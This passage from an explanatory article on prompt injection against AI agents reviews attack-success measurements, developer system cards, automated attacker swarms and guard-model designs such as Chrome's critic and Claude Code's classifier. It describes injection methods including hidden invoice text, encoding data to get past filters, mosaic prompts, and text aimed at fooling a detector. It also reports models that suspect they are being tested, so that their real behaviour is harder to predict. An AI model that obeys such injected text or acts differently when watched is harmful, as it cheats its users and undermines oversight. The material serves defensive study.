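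In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They would have been higher if concealment hadn't been required. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Attacks that the agent reveals can also do harm, since a firm that has paid a false invoice loses the money even if the agent reports the mistake.

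Counting by attempt also makes the models look safer than counting by scenario. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one succeeded in all 37. One attack template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for the same models with it on.

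After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, including models that the attacks had not originally targeted. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Among Google's models, the rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models had attack success rates under 1%.

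That is a large improvement, but many attacks in the set are weak. Most of them had succeeded on models that were easy to break, and such attacks rarely work on strong models. None of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the set had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. The organisers also gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, so some of the later improvement may come from training on them.

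### What the developers report

Developers release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards contain detailed injection results. Four articles summarise them, two in VentureBeat and two in The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). "Safeguards" in the table means extra protections that Anthropic runs around the model.

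| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200; with safeguards, 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 31.5% per attempt; with safeguards, 0.5% |
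| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Rows for different tests are not comparable. Where two models took the same test, the newer one did better, most clearly in the fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser result for Opus 4.8 shows how much safeguards can help, since nearly a third of attempts succeeded against the model alone, according to VentureBeat. The 0% for Opus 5 may also include safeguards, so it may not measure the model alone. The tests also use different attackers. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work, and it may miss attacks that a trained attacker would find.

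Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when Anthropic tested it as an agent without safeguards.

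OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers much less. According to VentureBeat, its one section on injections deals only with known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as mail. The GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6 are far more informative. For the scores under 1%, Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report for Gemini 4. These results can't be used to rank the three companies, because each chose its own attackers, scenarios and way of counting.

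A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic found that its November 2026 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody has shown that such suspicion distorts the results of injection tests.

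### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

Attacks by humans had nearly stopped being a useful test by November 2026, when Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether frontier models had solved the problem of injected instructions. They used Gemini to build 100 scenarios from 249 invented tools in 53 fields, such as banking, music and tutoring. Each scenario pairs a user's task from one field with an attacker's goal from an unrelated one. In their example, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and pulse readings. The attacker's text appears in the response from the last tool the agent needs for the user's task.

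The goals were deliberately harmless because a model may refuse to send a password to a stranger when it recognises theft, even if it hasn't noticed that the instruction came from an email. With a harmless goal, the model has to judge the instruction by its source. Kurakin and colleagues add that individually harmless steps can be harmful together. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks, but together they amount to ransomware.

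An attack succeeded if, in its next turn, the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with practically all the right values. A call that recorded the wrong pulse, for example, didn't count. The attacker was a swarm of 16 copies of one model, divided into eight teams. After each attack, the copy that wrote it received a score and a record of the agent's actions. Copies could also read each other's notes and best attempts. The teams started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Each copy had 20 trials per scenario, so the swarm had up to 320.

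The defending models reasoned before acting, and the attacker couldn't see this reasoning. Google normally surrounds the Gemini models with separate models that detect malicious instructions and with system-level safeguards, but Kurakin and colleagues switched these defences off. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attack failed.

| Defender | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 trials | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 trials | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 trials |
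|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks best, but a swarm of its own copies still succeeded against it in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Thirteen of these successes came in the first 150 trials and 21 in the remaining 170, so the swarm was still finding successful attacks late in its trial budget. Attacks succeeded against the three open-weight models in almost every scenario, although these models do well on ordinary tests of ability.

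### Why the attacker's strength matters

In the main comparison, none of the three weaker Gemini models beat Argon in any scenario within 150 trials, so a developer who had tested Argon only against them would have reported perfect resistance. When Argon was also the attacker, its resistance fell to 87%. In a further run by Kurakin and colleagues, Argon's resistance was 99.1% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 92% when this attacker could read Argon's reasoning.

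Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's copies consulted the shared results more often than other attackers' copies did, and gathered sooner around promising approaches. They were also better at making the unrelated action look like part of the user's task and at avoiding suspicious wording. Across five attacking models, those with higher scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, were mostly better at injection too, but five models are too few to establish a trend. The three Flash models were about equally strong as attackers, and only Argon was clearly stronger than the rest.

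If the pattern holds, a deployed model becomes less safe over time even if it doesn't change, because attackers can switch to newer models. It can also become less safe within a single campaign, as the attacker learns what works. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies but kept a record of what worked from one scenario to the next, the defender resisted only 5% of scenarios within 150 trials, compared with 34% when Argon used a fixed collection of strategies. Kurakin and colleagues did not report this test with Argon as the defender, so Argon's 66% may overstate its resistance to an attacker that learns between scenarios.

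However, a criminal may not have an attacking model as strong as the one in the study. The Gemini models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which might block an outsider who asked for injections. Anyone can use open-weight models, but Argon resisted those much better. It resisted about 97% of scenarios within 150 trials when Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 attacked, and all of them when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attacked.

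### What this means for a private inbox

The study shows that the weakness remains. The agent had no reason to record a stranger's pulse while booking a tutoring session, and the idea came only from a tool's output. A model that reliably ranked instructions by source would have ignored it in all 100 scenarios, however persuasive the text. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone and should add other layers of defence.

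The study is much weaker evidence about how often someone will steal from a user through an email. A model that records an unwanted pulse reading might still refuse to transfer money, and the study was designed to exclude such caution. The attacker also had up to 320 trials, with a score after each one. Someone emailing a stranger usually gets no feedback unless the attack works, and 300 strange emails would probably attract attention. The swarm stopped as soon as one attack worked, so the results don't show whether the same text would work a second time or after a differently worded request.

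Attacks succeeded much less often in a smaller comparison in the same study. Kurakin and colleagues ran a version of their attacker on 80 AgentDojo cases, where the goals are malicious. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outside defences on. It succeeded in 6 cases within 25 trials, while an existing public attack tool succeeded in 2. In the main study, GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of scenarios within 150 trials. The two tests differ in their goals, outside defences and number of trials, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

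The limit on trials protects a user less than it seems to, because an attacker can open his own account with the same assistant, fill a mailbox with plausible messages and test his email there as often as he likes. GPT-Red similarly practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one. In the Gray Swan data, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the organisers reran them on the same model. The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask and what else the agent will have read, and an attack that worked in testing may fail if he guesses wrong. We know of no measurement of how often attacks tested this way still work against a real user, so it is hard to estimate one person's risk from the figures above.

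### When an agent settles on complying

Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they act. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outcome is already fixed when the agent reads an injection or depends on the reasoning that follows. They replayed AgentDojo episodes until the agent had just read the injection, then let the agent continue several times from that point.

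Let *p* be the share of continuations from one such point that end in compliance, and *y* the share across all points. Jia and colleagues calculate

V = Var(*p*) / (*y*(1 − *y*)),

which is the part of the variation in outcomes that was fixed at reading. If half the points always lead to compliance and the other half never do, V is 1. If every point leads to compliance half the time, V is 0 and everything depends on what comes afterwards.

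For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. To see how the remaining variation was settled, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model finish it several times from each one. In the banking suite, 66% of the variation was fixed once the model had read its input, 78% once it had written 30% of its reasoning, and 87% once it had written 70%. The model therefore moves gradually towards compliance or refusal, and what it writes along the way affects the result.

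Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer. It lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62% to 80% and for a small Nemotron model from 6% to 51%. In the Gray Swan reruns, attacks succeeded slightly less often on Kimi K2 with reasoning than without. The high rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were measured with AgentDojo's default fixed attack, so the claim that such attacks had stopped working by mid-2025 isn't true of every smaller model from that time. Jia and colleagues' rates also include partial compliance, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, which AgentDojo's own check doesn't count.

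The agents tested were mostly small or old, all the tests used AgentDojo, and most of the models continued from a history that Qwen3-8B had produced, so the exact shares may be quite different for a model like Argon. But with reasoning on, two runs of the same case gave different results up to 35% of the time, so running each case once doesn't show that a model reliably resists an injection. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand people who use the same assistant, the injection may work on some of them even if it failed in the developer's single test.

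## The case for and against a second model as guard

Even a model that resists most injections follows some of them, so Google, Anthropic and others add a second model as a guard. The guard inspects what the agent reads, writes or is about to do, and can block it. The classifier that missed the EchoLeak email was a guard of this kind. Security researchers disagree about how much a guard helps, because an injection that works on the agent may also work on the guard.

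### Where a guard can stand

| Position | What the guard reads | What it returns | What happens on a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening incoming text | An email, web page or file, before the agent reads it | Suspicious or not | Software withholds the text or adds a warning to it |
| Reviewing output | The agent's answer or draft | Acceptable or not | The user gets an error message, or the agent writes a new answer |
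| Judging actions | The user's request and the proposed tool call | Allow or deny, sometimes with a reason | The call doesn't run, and the agent tries another way or asks the user |

In the invoice example, a guard that screens mail has a good chance of catching the white text, because it receives the words without their colour and a printer's bill would not normally contain a note to an AI agent. It would have little reason to flag the changed account number, since genuine bills contain account numbers too.

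Reviewing the output helps least here, because the money has gone by the time the agent reports the bill as paid. If that report mentioned the new account, the guard might still alert someone in time to recall the payment. Output review is better suited to attacks that work through the answer, such as EchoLeak, which used an image address in the answer.

A guard that judges actions could deny the agent's attempt to replace the supplier's account number on file, because the firm asked the agent only to pay bills. The payment is harder to judge because it looks like a normal amount going to a known supplier. The guard would notice a problem only if it could compare the payment's account number with the one on file, and even that check would fail if the edit had already gone through, because the two numbers would match.

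Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a coding agent with two guards. A probe scans files, web pages and other tool results, and warns the agent if something looks like an injection. A classifier judges the riskier actions before they run, but reading files and editing inside the user's project need no approval. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and is told to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user.

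### Willison's argument against guards

Willison argued against guard models in September 2022, when people were proposing to classify the incoming text or the output. Broken into steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. The guard is a language model, so injected text can mislead it just as it can mislead the agent.
2. The guard has to read the attacker's text to do its job.
3. One message can therefore address both models. Willison's example, by Marco Bueno, gives the main model an order and also tells the injection detector to report nothing.
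4. Nobody fully understands these models, so nobody can list the inputs on which the guard will fail, or be certain that a further model has closed the gap.
5. An attacker needs only one gap, and will look until he finds it.

Willison concluded that the idea was "fundamentally flawed", because a secure system needs a defence that is certain to work. He allowed that stopping 95% of attacks may be enough for some applications, and that a filter may work where an application accepts only a restricted kind of language. An agent with a mailbox can't restrict its input this way, because people write to it in ordinary prose.

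He also objected to the false positives described in the first section. A filter that checks email for injections might hold back a security newsletter, or a colleague's warning that quotes the false invoice.

This objection is much weaker against a guard that judges actions. *ActGuard* (2026) checks whether a text makes the agent's next action deviate from what one would reasonably expect at that point, rather than whether the text is suspicious. If the action does deviate, a verifier looks for the words responsible, masks those it confirms as malicious, and has the agent choose its action again. A newsletter about injections should therefore pass if the agent only summarises it.

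### A narrower job

A guard can be harder to fool than the agent even if both are language models. The agent has to follow a long task through a lot of messy text, while the guard answers one question. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says Chrome's guard has less context than the agent but a simpler job, since it only approves or rejects an action. A developer can also train a guard separately on attacks and harmless cases, without needing it to stay good at other tasks. An attacker who fools only the guard gains nothing, because the guard has no tools.

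How much this helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same attacks. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(agent complies) × P(guard misses the action, given that the agent complied).

Suppose the agent complies with 5% of injections and the guard misses 10% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of injections succeed. If every injection that works on the agent also gets past the guard, 5% still succeed.

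The truth probably lies between these two views. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models too, so different models share weaknesses. Chrome's agent and guard both use Gemini, and Claude Code's both use Claude. This may make the agent and guard more likely to fall for the same attacks, but neither Parker nor Anthropic reports how often that happens.

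### Hiding the attacker's text from the guard

Willison's argument depends heavily on the guard reading the attacker's text, but a guard that judges actions doesn't have to read it. In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. According to Parker, the Critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

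Parker says the design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text from the planner rather than using a second model as a guard. Chrome's planner still reads such text. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the Critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature and says it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". That claim is stronger than any in Parker's account, which calls the Critic one layer among several. Neither account gives a success rate, so we don't know how often the guard works.

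Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. It also removes the agent's explanations because they might include arguments that the user had already approved something. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the user's stored passwords and keys to an outside address. The classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can still block the action because the user never asked for anything of the kind.

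Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also saw the explanations and tool results, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

A guard like this can catch mistakes as well as attacks, and Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for mistakes and overeager behaviour. Such a guard might have saved Summer Yue's emails if it had kept her messages in its own input, because her order to wait would still have been there even if the agent's shortened history no longer contained it.

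But a guard without access to tool results often can't determine where a value came from. If the user never gave a job's number, Anthropic's classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Similarly, in the invoice example, the guard can check the payment but not whether the agent took the account number from the firm's records or from a stranger's email.

*AgentVisor* (2026) gives its guard slightly more information by adding a structured history of earlier calls, with a short summary of what each one returned. A summary could reveal that the account on file is different, but it could also contain some of the attacker's words. The delimiters that *AgentVisor* puts around the history have the weakness described in the first section.

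### What still reaches the guard

The arguments of a tool call can contain attacker text too. If an injection gets the agent to copy a sentence into a reply or a payment reference, a guard that inspects the whole call will read that sentence. Parker claims only that the Critic cannot be poisoned "directly" from the web, and he doesn't say which details of an action count as metadata. A developer could also hide free-text arguments from the guard, but then the guard could not detect a password in them.

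An attacker can also do all the harm by changing a single value in a tool call. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that a filter may accept a call to the intended tool even though an attacker has changed its recipient, amount or destination. The false invoice leads to a call with the right tool, supplier and amount but the wrong account number.

When an agent delegates part of its task, the second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be. A guard watching only the second agent would mistake a hijacked first agent's instructions for the user's. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while it can still compare the instructions with what the user said. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

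OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, rather than orders to a machine. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which read like a colleague's follow-up about a company reorganisation. In a test with one particular user request, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time. OpenAI says filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

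The invoice example shows why a more capable guard would not be enough. Suppose the attacker leaves out the white text and writes only that the printer has changed banks. A printer that really had changed banks could send an identical email. A guard that reads only the email cannot tell the two apart, so it must either risk letting the fraud through or hold up honest suppliers. The sender's address may expose the attacker, but not if he has broken into the printer's mail account. The firm would still have to check the account number independently.

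### Can anyone know where a guard fails?

A guard's failures come in recognisable kinds, so Willison's claim that nobody can list them is only partly right. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

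Anthropic knew what kind of failure this was, but when it reworded the classifier's instructions, it found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It later strengthened the classifier after an outside test. The new version caught many more attacks but missed about 2% of those the old one had stopped, a trade-off programmers don't expect when they repair a faulty database query.

Two theoretical papers address whether a perfect guard is possible in principle. Both deal mainly with filters that stop a model from producing harmful material, often material that a user has requested, so their results apply only partly to prompt injection.

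#### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm, and therefore no guard, can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the rules permit everything or nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a guard that is right about most programs and refuses the ones it can't judge. The result matters more for an agent that writes and runs code than for one that pays bills.

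Their next result does hold for texts of limited length. Let *P* be the set of outputs that the guard permits. Glukhov and colleagues assume that:

- the model can apply any reversible encoding *g* that someone describes to it;
- the recipient may know how to undo *g*;
- a forbidden text *x* stays forbidden in its encoded form *g*(*x*), because the recipient can recover it.

Suppose that *P* contains some texts but not all. Then some encoding turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, as when two people agree that a shopping list stands for a password. A guard given only the list can't determine whether it is a code, so by the third assumption it must forbid the list. But the list is in *P*, which is a contradiction, so *P* must contain every text or none.

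An attacker can extract any text bit by bit with as few as two permitted outputs, by using one for 0 and the other for 1. The Claude chat leak described earlier used a similar idea, with the agent spelling out a user's name through its choices among harmless links.

The strict result covers only guards that see the output alone. A guard that also reads the input might notice the instruction to encode something. Designs like Chrome's and Claude Code's withhold untrusted input from the guard so that an attacker can't persuade it, but this also prevents the guard from seeing the attacker explain the encoding.

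Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can get something harmful by requesting harmless parts separately, which they call a mosaic prompt. For example, a user might request the components of a spying program in separate conversations. This assumes that the user knows how to assemble the parts and that the filter sees only one at a time. They add that when a model's outputs are instructions to a tool, such as an email service, the tool might assemble the parts.

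A guard that sees a whole session has a better chance against this. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program.

#### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter that does much less computing than a model can protect it. They prove that for some models it can't. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. Solving one means calculating

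*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which takes *t* squarings one after another. Whoever created the puzzle knows the two prime factors of *n* and can use a shortcut. The construction then goes as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution as the key.
2. He generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model. Such a model normally picks its words partly at random, and he uses the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in place of the random numbers.
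3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It also assumes a model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, but argue that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

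An ordinary model would need instructions to decode the prompt, and a guard could see those instructions. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a guard must fail for Claude or Gemini.

A companion theorem covers output filters, including those that use more compute than the model. In this theorem, whether an output is harmful depends on a test that neither the model nor the filter can access. Ball and colleagues again construct both the test and the model for the proof.

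They also argue that if a filter were as capable as the model, a developer might as well use the filter in the model's place. This seems right if the model itself may be malicious, but not for prompt injection. Against prompt injection, the agent and the guard could be copies of one model, and the developer has reason to trust the guard more because no stranger has written to it. The guard can't replace the agent, because it would then have to read strangers' mail and would lose that advantage.

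The concern about lightweight filters is relevant in practice to Claude Code's classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and only the actions it flags get a more careful review. Anthropic instructs this first stage to err on the side of blocking, but an action that it passes runs without further review.

### One gap and several layers

Security engineers commonly combine defences that each fail sometimes, such as spam filters and staff training. An attack on Claude Code has to evade the probe, manipulate the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier allows. The classifier doesn't read the attacker's text. The Decoder reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these two guards and 0% with them. The 0% in the previous section's table therefore measures the model and its guards together.

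A guard that sometimes fails still makes an attacker do more work. Suppose it reduces the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds then falls from 63% to about 10%, but after 1,000 attempts it is back at 63%. The guard therefore helps a lot when an attacker targets one person and can't send hundreds of strange emails unnoticed. If an attacker instead writes once to each of a million users, the guard reduces the number of victims from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

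In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff considers guards close to worthless. He ran HackAPrompt, a large prompt injection competition, and sells courses and testing services in the same field. He says the number of possible prompts is a one followed by a million zeros, so a guard that catches 99% of attacks leaves far too many to test. The number of possible prompts proves little by itself, because a parameterised query also faces a practically unlimited number of inputs and handles them all. A guard's usefulness depends on how easily an attacker can find an input that gets past it.

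Schulhoff's experience with live contests is better evidence. Guards didn't discourage the participants, though some guards took a little longer to get past. But contestants lose nothing when a guard catches them, whereas a real service could record blocked attempts and close the attacker's account.

The value of a guard also depends on what it replaces, which is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research firm slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

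Willison has become somewhat more accepting of AI-based guards. In March 2026, he was still unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are not deterministic (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By August, he accepted that Claude Code's classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but he still worried about prompt injection and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

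Less than three weeks later, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got malicious code past the classifier. Willison added in an update that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* observes that each step looked reasonable by itself and the harm came from combining them, much as in Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic prompts. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the agent from doing so.

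Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends running the agent in an isolated environment. Willison likewise wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected the agent.

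## What tests of guard models found

Makers of guards usually report how well their guards stop attacks written before the guards existed. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

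### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- gradient attacks, which use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an LLM to write attacks and rewards it for those that score well;
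- search, in which an LLM writes variations on the most successful texts so far;
- a public competition with more than 500 human participants, which Schulhoff, who considers guards close to worthless, helped to organise.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. The success rate is therefore the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, not the chance that a single email gets through.

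Six of the twelve defences are not guards. Two of these change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best attacks on the other three succeeded 98–100% of the time.

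Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed collection of attacks had also failed to make image classifiers robust. Those classifiers became robust only when their developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI now trains its agents this way, using GPT-Red to generate the attacks.

### Detectors and hidden checks

The other six defences are guards. Four are detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON instead run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

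| Guard | How it decides | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI Detector | Small classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

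Many of the attacks that got past the detectors read like routine office notes. A detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues note that the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

Data Sentinel's check relies on an injection distracting a model from repeating the key. The attacker got around this by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it. In the test, the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted the model to sort spam instead. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

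MELON detects injections by running an agent twice. It first lets the agent run normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the second run makes any of the same calls, MELON reports an injection. The reasoning is that if an agent pays a stranger when its user hasn't asked for any payment, something it read must have prompted the payment.

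To beat this check, the attacker needs a text that triggers the attack's action only in the normal run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack found such texts in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, because some texts happened to behave that way. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped the defender only a little, and MELON's developers had already published it.

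These results don't apply directly to the guards around today's agents. The search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which showed when a rejected text had come close to passing. An attacker emailing a stranger's agent can't see that score, but can download most of these detectors and practise on a copy. The human participants also succeeded with limited feedback. In a smaller comparison, they succeeded as a group in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

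Three of the four detectors are small classifiers built on BERT, a much older and smaller language model that outputs a label and can't reason about what the user wanted. None of the twelve defences uses an LLM to compare a proposed action with the user's request, as the guards in Chrome and Claude Code do. The agent was also easier to fool than current ones. The agent behind Model Armor was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst result in the Gray Swan competition. An attack had to get past the guard and also control the agent, so an agent that was harder to fool would probably have lowered the attacks' success rates.

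Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attacks. But they don't think adding more detectors solves the problem, because their attacks also got past several detectors used together.

### Guards that reason before they decide

Newer guards often use an LLM that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Guards get less accurate as the text gets longer, and an agent's history can be very long. The guard in *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore first looks for the passages that led to the proposed action.

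It does this with attention weights, numbers inside a language model that measure how strongly each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the user's task, everything the agent has read and the action it proposes. Let *a*(*i*) be the average attention from the tokens of the action to token *i* of the text. AgentWatcher gives each run of ten tokens the score

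*S*(*i*) = (*a*(*i*) + *a*(*i* + 1) + … + *a*(*i* + 9)) / 10.

It takes the three highest-scoring runs that are far enough apart and keeps 150 tokens before and 50 tokens after each, for a total of at most 630 tokens. Another small model, Qwen3 4B, then reads these extracts along with the task, the action and a list of rules for what counts as an injection. It writes a short explanation, answers yes or no, and quotes any injected instruction it finds. Wang and colleagues trained this model on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injection.

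The table compares AgentWatcher with other guards on 200 AgentDojo cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. It gives results for two fixed attacks. The stronger one also tells the agent which tools to call.

| Guard | User tasks completed without an attack | Success of the basic attack | Success of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 22% |
| PromptArmor | 73% | 14% | 15% |
| Data Sentinel | 70% | 14% | 13% |
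| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73% | 7% | 5% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6% | 8% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% | 0% |

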